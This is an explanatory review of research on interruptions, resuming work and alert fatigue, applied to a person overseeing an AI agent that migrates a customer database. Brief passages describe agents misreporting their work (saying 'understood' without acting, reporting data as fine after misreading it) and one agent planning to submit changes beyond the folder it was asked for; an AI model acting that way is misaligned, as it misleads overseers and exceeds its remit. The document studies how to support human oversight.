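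However, three idle minutes may be too few. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took an average of five minutes to switch to their email after an alert, and more than seven to switch to two of the three messaging programs. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. They could seldom predict how long an agent would take, and 11 of the 12 switched to other work while they waited and often stayed on it longer than they intended. By the same reasoning, an owner who answers at 5:10 and then waits in case there is a second question may lose more time than the first question took. An estimate of when the agent will next need an answer might prevent this, but none of these studies tested one.

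Strain probably depends less on any single question than on how many there are and whether they seem worth asking. A study reported by the University of Queensland (2024) found that people performed worse after requests they considered pointless or outside their responsibilities, and that such requests could make them more anxious. Part of this evidence comes from 144 people recalling past interruptions, so it may partly reflect which ones annoyed them most. An owner would presumably consider a question pointless if the agent could have answered it by reading a file it already had.

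The error results matter most when the owner is partway through a fixed sequence, such as copying twelve prices from one sheet to another. Pressing "allow" takes about as long as the shortest interruptions in the UNRAVEL experiment. It could make the owner skip a price or enter one twice. The risk should be smaller than in the laboratory if the owner can still see the last filled cell, and greater if the approval prompt covers it.

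## How do memory load and task structure change the cost of returning?

When the agent's question interrupts the customer database owner's work on the proposal at 5:10, the half-written paragraph stays on the screen, but the owner's plan to mention the delivery charge in the next sentence exists only in their head. Psychologists have studied how people remember such plans during an interruption and what helps people recall them.

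### Goals as memories that fade

Much of the later research on interruptions relies on a model from *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). Altmann and Trafton define a goal as a mental representation of an intention to do something, such as "add the delivery charge". They argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade with time and interfere with one another. Earlier theories often gave goals a special place in memory, arranged like a stack of plates, so that finishing the top goal always exposed the one beneath it. Under those theories, a person returning from an interruption would find the old goal intact.

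In their model, every goal has a level of activation, which represents how readily it comes to mind. When people ask themselves what they were doing, they retrieve whichever goal is most active at that moment. Each retrieval makes a goal more active, and time makes it less active:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has retrieved it, T is the time since they formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of retrievals adds about 0.69 to the activation, and doubling the time subtracts about 0.35. The formula is an approximation that treats the retrievals as evenly spread over the goal's life. Measuring T in minutes instead of seconds would shift every goal's activation by the same amount, so only the differences between goals matter.

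Altmann and Trafton assume that someone who concentrates on a goal can retrieve it ten times a second. Suppose the owner thinks about the delivery charge for 1.5 seconds, which makes 15 retrievals. The agent's question then arrives. A minute after forming the first goal, the owner spends another 1.5 seconds on a new one, finding out which address is more recent. If the owner doesn't think about either goal again, their activation changes as follows:

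| Seconds since the first goal | Delivery charge | Address |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.51 | not yet formed |
| 61.5 | 0.65 | 2.51 |
| 121.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The delivery charge always stays less active than the newer goal, because it is older and both got the same attention. But the gap narrows, and activation also fluctuates randomly, so the wrong goal sometimes comes to mind. This interference limits how much it helps to concentrate on any one goal. Altmann and Trafton calculate that in a puzzle where a new goal comes up about every seven seconds, people do best to spend one to two seconds on each. If they spend half a second, they lose the goal before the next one arrives, and if they spend three, old goals stay active enough to interfere with new ones.

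If the owner rehearses the delivery charge 15 more times during the second minute, its activation at the end is 1.00, which is again higher than the address's. The rehearsals take only a second and a half in total, but the owner has to fit them in while dealing with the agent's question.

An owner who doesn't rehearse the goal needs a cue, something in their surroundings or thoughts that is linked to the goal and makes it more active in memory. According to the model, the link forms only if the owner attends to the cue and the goal together before leaving the task, and the cue helps only if they notice it again afterwards. If the owner was looking at the price list when the delivery charge came to mind, seeing the list again should bring the plan back. Altmann and Trafton therefore expect the interruption lag, the few seconds between an alert and the interruption itself, such as while a phone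 rings, to matter a great deal.

Their evidence came from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and keep having to postpone one move until they have made others. Their model and a rival model with a stack both closely matched the time people took over each move. Errors were a better test, because the rival model never makes a wrong move. Without further adjustment, their model predicted an average of 17.7 moves for puzzles with four disks and 50.6 for puzzles with five. People took 19.2 and 53.5, when the fewest possible are 15 and 31. Nobody interrupted these people from outside, so in 2002 the claims about phones and alerts were still predictions. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended the model to remembering to do something later.

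### Interruptions of up to a minute

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested the model's predictions about interruptions. Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to set a show's start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and they had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. When the recorder came back, with the cursor where they had left it, the researchers measured the time until the first click. They excluded clicks on the wrong button, so the time is a fairly pure measure of resumption lag.

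In the first experiment, 12 students had interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click on returning took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they worked undisturbed. Each extra second away added about 0.03 seconds. The second experiment, with 12 more students, extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The lag kept growing, but more and more slowly, and a logarithmic curve fitted the averages almost perfectly: the lag in milliseconds was 1,032 plus 189.4 times the natural logarithm of the seconds away. These are the values on that curve:

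| Seconds away | 3 | 8 | 13 | 23 | 38 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumption lag (seconds) | 1.24 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.80 |

In the third experiment, Monk and his co-authors divided 36 students into three groups and varied how demanding the interruption was. One group saw a blank screen and could think freely about the recorder. Another followed the aeroplane. The third heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and had to judge whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the previous letter. In a pilot test, people doing this letter task could not think about the recorder at all.

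| During the interruption | Average lag (seconds) | Added per extra second away | Wrong next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.32 | 0.011 | 2% |
| Following the aeroplane | 1.61 | 0.013 | 1% |
| Comparing letters | 1.79 | 0.039 | 6% |

The letter task made people slower and less accurate, and it made their lag in resuming grow faster with time away. This is what the model predicts if the task prevents rehearsal. Even with a blank screen the lag grew with time, so rehearsal didn't fully prevent forgetting. The aeroplane group is harder to interpret because its lag grew less than half as fast as in the first two experiments, and the increase was not statistically significant. Hodgetts and Jones found that people doing a different puzzle, the Tower of London, also took longer to resume an interrupted goal after longer interruptions and after more complex ones.

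If this carries over to agents, a hard question takes the owner more effort to answer and also makes it harder to return to the proposal afterwards. To answer "Which of these two addresses is right?", the owner may have to search old invoices, and they can't keep the delivery charge in mind while they search. They can easily remember the charge while answering "May I skip the test accounts?" The agent could often make the harder question easier by finding the invoices before asking.

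In the first experiment, students clicked every 0.51 seconds between interruptions, nearly twice as fast as when they worked undisturbed. The first click after an interruption was 0.6 seconds late compared with their undisturbed pace, but about a second late compared with their pace between interruptions. Interrupted people also worked faster, and finished sooner, in the email experiment by Mark and her colleagues.

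### Why seconds cannot stand in for hours

An earlier study, Gillie and Broadbent's *What makes interruptions disruptive?* (1989), found that the length of an interruption made no difference. People played a computer adventure game in which they memorised a list of five or seven items, then visited places such as a baker's to collect them. Partway through some lists, the game stopped and they had to do mental arithmetic. The interruptions lasted 30 seconds for ten people and two and three-quarter minutes for ten others.

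Neither group was significantly slower on the interrupted lists. The averages differed by 2.3 seconds per item with the short interruption and 2.6 seconds with the long one, but with ten people in each group, this could easily be chance. Gillie and Broadbent concluded that length alone doesn't make an interruption disruptive. In their later experiments, interruptions disrupted the game if they involved similar material or more complex arithmetic.

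Monk and colleagues offer two reasons why the earlier study missed the effect of length. First, it measured how long players took to collect each item, which was around 20 seconds and would hide a delay of a second or less in getting started. Second, most forgetting happens early, so little more is forgotten after the first 30 seconds.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a logarithmic curve keeps rising as it flattens, and the increase depends on the ratio between two times. Going from 30 seconds to two and three-quarter minutes multiplies the time away by 5.5, whereas going from 3 to 13 seconds multiplies it by 4.3. If the fitted curve continued that far, the longer pair would differ by 0.32 seconds and the shorter pair by 0.28. The effect should still have been there, but Gillie and Broadbent had no way to detect it. Their players could also call up the full list, or an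 inventory of what they had already taken, at any time, so anyone who lost track could check.

The shape of the curve also makes it unsafe to apply these results to a long absence. If the early increase of 0.03 seconds per second continued in a straight line, an hour away would add almost two minutes to the lag, but the fitted curve gives a lag of 2.6 seconds after an hour and 2.8 seconds after four. Both calculations use data from the same students, and neither is a believable estimate for a proposal. Monk and his co-authors draw no conclusions beyond one minute.

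The tasks also differ. The students only had to remember which button came next, and the cursor was still near it. After several hours away, the owner is unlikely to remember any of the next sentence, and will have to read the page and work out a new plan. The time this takes depends far more on the page and the plan than on how fast a memory fades.

*Interruption, recall and resumption*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 59 publications by Ghibellini and Meier, found no memory advantage for interrupted tasks. The popular belief that unfinished work stays in the mind until people complete it comes from experiments in the 1920s by Bluma Zeigarnik, who gave people a series of small tasks, interrupted half of them, and reported that people later recalled more of the interrupted ones. The meta-analysis did find a general tendency to go back to interrupted tasks when nothing prevented it, which Maria Ovsiankina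 had reported in 1928.

So the owner will probably want to return to the proposal, but can't count on its being unfinished to help them remember it. The wish to return may also be weaker at work than in a laboratory. In one experiment that Ghibellini and Meier describe, people went back to a task noticeably less often when they were promised money for taking part. In an office study that Parnin and Rugaber cite, people never resumed 40% of the tasks that someone else had interrupted.

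### Stopping between subtasks

How much a person has to remember rises and falls during a task. After typing the last price in a table, the owner needs to remember very little. Halfway through adding up a discount, they may be holding three numbers and a reason in mind. A breakpoint is a boundary between two parts of a task, where the person has little to remember, so an interruption there should do less damage.

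Adamczyk and Bailey tested this in *If Not Now, When?* (2004). They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one part ended and another began. People agreed on 60% to 80% of the boundaries. Sixteen other people then corrected a document, summarised a short news film and searched the web for a citation. During some of these tasks, a news story filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it before continuing. The researchers triggered the story at a boundary that most people had agreed on, in the middle of a step, or at a random time. In the document task, the predicted best moment was just after someone finished a correction, and the predicted worst was while they were making one.

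People rated their annoyance, frustration and time pressure after each task, and all three were significantly lower with interruptions at the best moments than at the worst. They also rated the interrupting program as more respectful of their work. The best-known result is a 56% difference in annoyance, which the paper reports in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, annoyance falls 56% from the worst moment to the best. In the results section, it rises 56% from the best moment to the worst, which is a reduction of only 36% when measured from the worst moment. The results section is more detailed, so 36% is the safer figure.

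In practice, however, designers would usually be replacing interruptions at arbitrary times, not deliberately bad ones. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Time pressure was the only rating that was significantly better at the best moments than at random ones. The film task probably also exaggerated the harm of a badly timed interruption, because the news story covered the picture while the film was playing, and few interruptions at work hide what a person is trying to watch. Some people turned the sound down until they had dealt with the story.

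The timing of the interruption had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on resumption lag. But the software recorded events only to the nearest second, and the researchers counted people as having resumed as soon as they brought the task's window to the front. These measures would miss a delay as short as the one Monk and his colleagues found, as well as any time people spent looking at the document before they started working again. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that interruptions are less unpleasant at breakpoints, but almost no evidence about whether breakpoints save time.

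Pupil measurements give some independent support to the idea behind breakpoints. Pupils widen when people are working hard mentally, and Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* describes research by Bailey which found that they returned to normal size immediately after people completed a subtask. Parnin and Rugaber see a possible drawback, since people who stop using the details of a finished part may also begin to forget them. Stopping there would make the next step easy to start, but leave the person worse prepared if they later have to change what they finished.

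The agent's task and the person's task have different breakpoints. The moment before the old database is deleted, at 8:45, is an obvious breakpoint in the migration, but the owner may be in the middle of a calculation then. An agent that can see only its own work can't tell, so stopping at the end of its own subtasks doesn't give the owner the benefit that Adamczyk and Bailey found.

### What programmers do when they come back

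Parnin and Rugaber's own study covers absences closer in length to those in agent work. They analysed about 10,000 programming sessions by 85 people, mostly volunteers but also 12 developers at one company. Software had recorded every edit and, for the company's developers, every move from one part of the code to another. A new session began whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes of inactivity, and the researchers measured the time to the first edit.

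Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained an edit, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. The company's developers started editing without first looking at other code in 7.5% of sessions. In 17%, they resumed editing in the method (a named block of code) that they had edited last. Developers who looked around first usually visited between 2 and 12 places before changing anything.

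They got going faster when they continued where they had left off:

| Time to first edit | Continued in the last method edited | Looked at other code first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |
| Longer | 8% | 19% |

The two columns may overlap, since some developers looked elsewhere and then came back to the same method. Returning to the same place may not cause the saving, because people may do so mainly when the remaining work is simple or they have been away only briefly.

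The logs show that before editing, the volunteers also opened a list of tasks or bugs in 9% of sessions, a list of errors and warnings in another 9%, and the history of earlier changes in 4%. In three-quarters of the sessions in which they checked tasks or errors, they made no edit for more than 30 minutes. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that these people may have been planning or fixing a configuration problem, in which case the delay was part of the work.

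All of these times may include more than resuming, because the logs don't show whether a programmer was returning to an old task or starting a new one, or whether they had been interrupted, had gone to lunch or had spent the break reading documentation. A new task may require ten minutes of reading code before changing it. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as upper limits on the time needed to resume.

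Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* reports that a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after an interruption. That roughly matches the 5 to 15 minutes in the table for the typical developer who looked at other code first, but the typical developer who continued in the same method took only 1 to 5 minutes. These are times to a first edit after a break of any kind, so they are recovery times only if everything people did before that edit was recovery. The article also gives 10% as the share of programmers who resumed within a minute after an interruption in the middle of a method. In the original analysis, editing resumed within a minute in 10% of all sessions, and in 35% of those where the programmer continued in the same method.

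### Notes and other reminders

If cues work as Altmann and Trafton propose, small changes to the screen should affect how fast people resume. Parnin and Rugaber describe an experiment in which researchers moved the mouse cursor from the last button a person had clicked to the corner of the screen. People then took longer to resume, even though nobody had told them to use the cursor as a reminder. In the video-recorder experiments, the cursor stayed in place throughout, but students still slowed down after longer and more demanding interruptions, so cues like this reduce the slowdown without removing it.

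Programmers also make their own reminders. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media. In a laboratory study with 15 professional developers, people who could see an automatic summary of their earlier activity completed nearly twice as many tasks as those with only their own notes. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant, so the result is promising but not established. It does fit a practical weakness of notes, which is that people have to predict what they will forget.

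In earlier research that Parnin and Rugaber summarise, written notes helped people recall what they had to do, but people who wrote things down remembered less of the surrounding detail than those who made a mental note. A note saying "Add delivery charge" will remind the owner to add it, but may not remind them why they had decided to charge this client less.

Deliberate rehearsal is less promising than the model makes it seem. Adamczyk and Bailey cite an experiment in which training people to rehearse during the interruption lag made them perform worse on a complex task. The training may have taken attention away from the task. Writing a note takes a few seconds, whereas rehearsal competes with whatever the person is doing for as long as it lasts.

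Whether people get those few seconds depends on how the agent contacts them. A notification in the corner of the screen lets the owner finish the sentence or type "delivery charge next" before turning to the agent. An approval prompt that covers the document removes both the time and the cue. None of these researchers compared the two with a real agent, but the difference follows from the model, and a prompt that waits a few seconds barely delays the migration.

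### Cheap and expensive returns

When the owner checks the agent's log at 7:30, between two sections of the proposal, the proposal should be easy to return to. The owner has no half-formed sentence to remember, the decision about the test accounts is easy, and the next section's heading is on the screen as a cue. Adamczyk and Bailey's evidence suggests that the breakpoint should make the interruption less irritating, and the video-recorder experiments suggest that the easy decision should help the owner resume sooner.

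The question at 5:10 is the opposite case because it arrives in the middle of a paragraph, requires a search through customer records and may hide the document. If the owner then returns to a different part of the proposal, Parnin and Rugaber's data suggest a slower start, although it's unclear from the data how much of the delay comes from the change of place. The time spent on the question probably matters less than these factors. In the video-recorder experiments, replacing a blank screen with the mentally demanding letter task added 0.47 seconds to the average lag. Making the interruption about 19 times longer, from 3 to 58 seconds, added only slightly more, at 0.56 seconds.

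These comparisons support asking easier questions and waiting until people reach a stopping point more strongly than they support keeping every exchange as short as possible. A two-minute conversation between sections may well disrupt the owner's work less than a 20-second one in the middle of a calculation.

All of this evidence concerns people returning to work that stayed as they left it. The proposal stays that way, but the database keeps changing because the agent copies records while the owner writes. A note from 5:20 can remind the owner what they were thinking then, but the database may have changed since.

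## What does a person need to take over work that an agent has moved on?

At 8:45 the agent asks permission to delete the old customer database. The owner last looked at the log at 7:30. Since then the agent has copied thousands of records, perhaps dealt with the mismatch from 6:40, and probably made some choices it didn't mention. No note or cue can remind the owner of any of this, because they never knew it.

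What the owner does remember may also be out of date. At 5:20 they checked the first 500 records and saw that the dates were right. If the agent switched at 8:00 to a faster import method that reads dates differently, the owner remembers the check correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it. When people resume their own work, the main difficulty is that their memory of it has faded. When an agent has kept working in the meantime, a clear memory may do more harm than a faded one, because an owner who feels sure is less likely to look again than one who knows they have forgotten.

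### Finding the work and understanding it

*Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) divides the return to an agent's work into three problems. Execution continuity means keeping the agent's process running while the person is away. Workspace recognition means finding the right piece of work again, and context recovery is the effort of catching up.

Existing software does much better on the first two. Common terminal programs keep an agent running after its window closes, and dashboards such as ParallelPilot show what each coding agent is doing. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a worksheet program keep line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF, then goes to a meeting. An hour later, the agent reports that it has finished. The person finds the right window at once, but still has to remember the request, notice that the agent fixed only the preview, and tell it to fix the export.

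Omo gives each project a permanent place, either a room in the game Minecraft or a desk in a code editor. Its two developers hope the familiar place will remind people what they meant to do there. They have no evidence that it helps anyone but themselves, and they cite an experiment in which going back to the original room did not restore people's memory. They also warn that a familiar desk could make people feel they understand work they haven't checked. Even if the idea succeeds, a place can only remind the owner of things they once knew, so it can't help them learn what the agent has chosen since 7:30.

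The experiment that Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan may be more useful than the rooms. People would leave several small projects and return after a short break, and again the next day. While they were away, an agent would have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give an appropriate next instruction.

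### The out-of-the-loop problem

Research on automation describes a related difficulty called the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who supervises automation without doing the work loses awareness and readiness. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task that people did with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a specialised field. When the expert system failed, people who had lost situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide for themselves.

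This loss depended heavily on how much control people had while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that its most likely cause was the shift from actively working out what to do to passively receiving the results. For this reason, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

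If that explanation is right, making a few of the decisions will prepare the owner to take over better than watching the agent's log scroll past. An owner who chose at 5:10 which of two addresses to keep had to think about how the old database stored addresses, and may notice later if something looks wrong. However, Endsley and Kiris studied people supervising a system, whereas the owner was writing a proposal. Drivers who read or watch films while their car drives itself are a closer comparison.

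### Drivers who take back control

Some automated cars let the driver do other things until the car meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond, with 4,556 participants. The time was counted from the car's request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

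Comparisons within the same study show what lengthened or shortened the time:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 |
| A hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 |
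| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 |

*Five or fewer studies.

Earlier reviews found that drivers given longer warnings took over more slowly but did it better. They were probably slower because they had time to spare, not because they were less able to take over. A driver with 20 seconds can finish a sentence and look in the mirrors first. Zhang and her co-authors therefore want researchers to separate how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to. Drivers also take longer when they are holding a device than when they are only looking at one, which suggests that much of the delay comes from freeing their hands.

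Research on drivers taking back control of a car gives reason to doubt that takeover time measures understanding. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready to drive hardly varies between situations, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex. Working out what is happening on the road takes longer. In one experiment in the review, drivers given a seven-second warning took over after 2.89 seconds on average but still had low awareness of the situation.

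Liang and her co-authors also compared the warning times that ten studies recommended with the time drivers took to take over. The recommended warnings were on average 6.00 seconds longer than the takeover itself, which took 2.65 seconds. This doesn't show that six extra seconds is optimal, because eight of the ten studies recommended the longest warning they had tested or a longer one. But drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms and not respond.

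Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that the meta-analysis covers averages, so some individuals may have needed far longer. Drivers' times also varied more in conditions where the average was slower. A designer who plans for the average driver will give slow drivers too little time, especially in those conditions.

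None of these times in seconds applies to a database migration. A driver who looks up can see the road, whereas an owner who opens an approval prompt sees one sentence about deleting a database and has to search for the rest. The order of events probably does carry over, in that people can act before they understand. A fast answer to a prompt is therefore little evidence that it was informed. A louder alert might get the owner to the screen sooner, but they would still have to read the record counts.

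An agent that can't stop safely, such as one halfway through switching the live website, should contact the owner early enough to give them time to read about the problem and think, not just time to press a button.

### Keeping people involved during short waits

Another approach is to keep people from losing track of the work. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents at work and found that they often drifted to other tasks. Ten also often watched the agent to catch mistakes or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most described the running log as hard to follow, and one kept missing when the agent finished despite watching for it. The participants wanted help they could ignore and disliked the idea of pop-ups.

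The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. It can read the agent's work but can't change it. Under the chat, Sidecar lists ideas to explore and choices the agent has made that the person's request left open. For example, someone who asks for a tool to plan a shared meal might see that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes per guest. Clicking the choice shows the code behind it.

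Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Eight made short videos with an AI system and eight built small web applications. Each person worked for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 minutes without it, in varying order. They waited for the agent 119 times in total, typically for a little over a minute.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
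| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling of fragmented attention (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of involvement in the agent's work (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people noticed an unwanted choice while the agent was still working. One of them realised from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building, wanted a different one and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

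People welcomed some of the extra mental demand because it came from thinking about their own project, but they also had to interpret each suggestion and relate it to what the agent was doing. Suggestions that looked too far ahead or arrived in quick succession were the most tiring. Which choices to show also depends on the person. A designer who couldn't code got questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, when she wanted to know where it had found the spacing and the font.

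These results are better evidence about attention than about understanding, because the researchers didn't grade the finished work or test whether people could explain what the agent had done. Time in other browser tabs also misses some distraction, since one participant kept the agent on screen and picked up their phone. Several people looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code. Five mentioned its novelty, and an hour-long session is too short for novelty to wear off. The experiment tested Sidecar as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the list of unstated choices contributed.

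The most relevant result for someone who has been away for hours is that people noticed wrong choices partway through a wait. They recognised a choice as wrong once they saw it stated, although they hadn't thought to rule it out in advance. A list of such choices could help the owner spot wrong ones at 8:45, though by then the agent may have done a lot of work that depends on them.

### When the agent loses its place

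Agents can also have trouble resuming work, so a person who returns can't assume that the agent still understands the job. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks, each delivered as a series of requests. In one version, the agent received all the requests for a task in a row. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same software project between requests. Each task had its own folder, so the agent's earlier code was still there, and both versions used the same hidden tests to determine whether the agent had succeeded.

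Every agent did worse when it had to switch, by 11.5 percentage points on average and by between 6.0 and 15.0 points individually. Claude Opus 5, for instance, solved 53.5% of the tasks without switching and 41.5% with it. Some agents applied one task's requirements to another, and some lost track of what remained to be done. One agent, at the final step, planned to submit the changes from all the folders instead of just the folder it had been asked for.

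Switching itself may not have caused the drop. The sessions with switching used between 4.5 and 11.1 times as much text as those without, so the agents may have struggled with length. A single-task session of equal length would have separated the effect of length from that of switching. Chang and his co-authors also used the results of earlier runs when they chose the tasks, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

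For two of the models, an add-on that picked out the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task raised success with switching from 31.5% to 42.5% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and from 43.0% to 46.5% (GLM-5.3). Adding a running summary of each task's goal, constraints, progress, pending work, relevant files and uncertainties raised it further, to 47.0% and 48.5%. With both, the models did about as well with switching as without it.

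An agent that inherits another agent's work is in a position more like the owner's, because it never saw the work being done. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a second agent continue from the same files. The second agent received either the files alone, the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings. The researchers repeated this with three models as the second agent, for 2,172 runs in all. The table gives the median number of steps, counting both the model's actions and the results it got back, and the share of tasks solved:

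| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46% | 49 steps, 43% | 175 steps, 34% |
| Files and full log | 41 steps, 52% | 21 steps, 49% | 73 steps, 49% |
| Files and summary | 53 steps, 51% | 33 steps, 44% | 123 steps, 44% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 steps, 51% | 39 steps, 44% | 125 steps, 45% |

Any account of the earlier work saved the second agent a lot of effort. The effect on success was smaller, and for the summary and the notes it was statistically significant only with Devstral. In about a third of the cases, the first agent had already solved the task and the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. In the 110 cases that still needed finishing, Gemma did slightly worse with a summary or notes than with the files alone.

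When notes failed, they had usually left out an exact test command or a warning, or the second agent had trusted the first one's interpretation and pursued an approach that didn't work. The full log avoided some of these omissions and gave the best results in most comparisons. But a person couldn't use the log in the same way, because it added about 80,000 characters to the second agent's instructions, which would take a person nearly an hour to read at six characters a word and 240 words a minute. The structured notes added about 2,800 characters, which would take about two minutes.

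The agent also has to act on what the person says when they return. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or editing an online shop. Partway through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed 55% of the tasks when the user added a requirement, compared with 13% when the update never arrived. Updates clearly help, but this comparison doesn't show how well the agent would have done with the full request from the start. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

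How the agents failed is more useful than the exact rates. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. It acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong route. Similarly, if the owner says at 7:30 to skip the test accounts, a reply of "understood" doesn't show that the agent has removed the ones it had already copied. In its next report, the agent should say what it did about the instruction.

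### What a handover report should contain

Putting these findings together gives a short report for the owner to read with the prompt at 8:45. The details are invented:

| Item | Example | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move all customer records to the new database, then delete the old one | Part of the summaries that helped agents in the study by Chang and colleagues |
| Changes since the last visit | Copying finished at 8:40; test accounts removed after the 7:30 instruction | Part of the notes that helped agents in the study by KC and Budathoki |
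| Choices the agent made without asking | Left out 38 customers who had no email address | Shown to people by Pu and colleagues, in waits of about a minute |
| Problems and doubts | The 6:40 mismatch came from rejected phone numbers; 4 records are still missing | Part of the notes and summaries for agents |
| Open question and next step | Delete the old database now? It can stay until morning | A recommended next step was part of the notes for agents |
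| Link to the evidence | Record counts, the list of 38 customers, the backup | Included in Sidecar and Omo, but never tested separately |

Nobody has tested the whole report on people returning after hours away. None of these researchers removed items one at a time either, so the only evidence for most rows is that they were part of a set of notes that worked. The evidence from human readers is strongest for listing unrequested choices, but it comes from only 16 people and short waits. The argument for linking to the evidence is practical, since a link lets the owner check a claim without reading the whole log.

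It also matters who writes each item. If the agent misread the dates, it will probably report that the dates are fine. KC and Budathoki had ordinary software list the changed files and the latest test results from the logs, and left only the interpretation to the model. Chang and his co-authors used summaries that separated the user's requirements, tool output and the agent's own claims. In the migration, the harness can count the records in both databases, and the report can mark "the mismatch is harmless" as the agent's opinion. The report should also include the time of the count. Hapuarachchi and Edwards found that one of their status labels still showed "working" after the agent had finished, and a count from 8:00 could mislead the owner just as easily.

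The choices will usually need sorting, because an agent that works for hours makes far more than anyone wants to read. People reported extra effort with Sidecar, so a list of 60 choices could well leave the owner worse informed than a list of five. The choice about the 38 missing customers belongs at the top, because deleting the old database would make it permanent. Minor choices, such as the name of a temporary file, can stay in the log.

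## What happens to attention when alerts are too frequent?

A good report at 8:45 helps only if the owner reads it. The owner probably looked at the 6:40 alert properly if it was the first of the evening, but may have swiped it away if it was the fortieth and the previous 39 had needed no action. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response to alerts when they are frequent and mostly need no action. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound alarms about patients and software warns doctors about the drugs they order.

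### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent takes is dangerous. This is the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous event occurs among all the cases checked. A monitoring program catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 5% of the safe ones, which sounds accurate. Over 100,000 actions, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
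|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

With 4,995 false alarms and 90 true ones, there are about 55 false alarms for each true one, and only 1.8% of alarms are real. Safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so flagging just 5% of them produces far more alarms than catching 90% of the dangerous ones. Catching every dangerous action would only lower the ratio to 50 false alarms for each true one. Flagging 0.5% of safe actions instead of 5% would lower it to five or six.

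Even the original alarm is informative, because a flagged action is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. Whether an alarm is worth checking depends on how much harm the danger would do. If each check takes two minutes, the owner spends 113 minutes on checks for every danger found. That is worthwhile if the danger is losing the only copy of the customer records, but not if it is a mislabelled column that takes ten minutes to fix. Someone who ignores these alarms may be careless, or may have correctly judged that checking them isn't worth the time.

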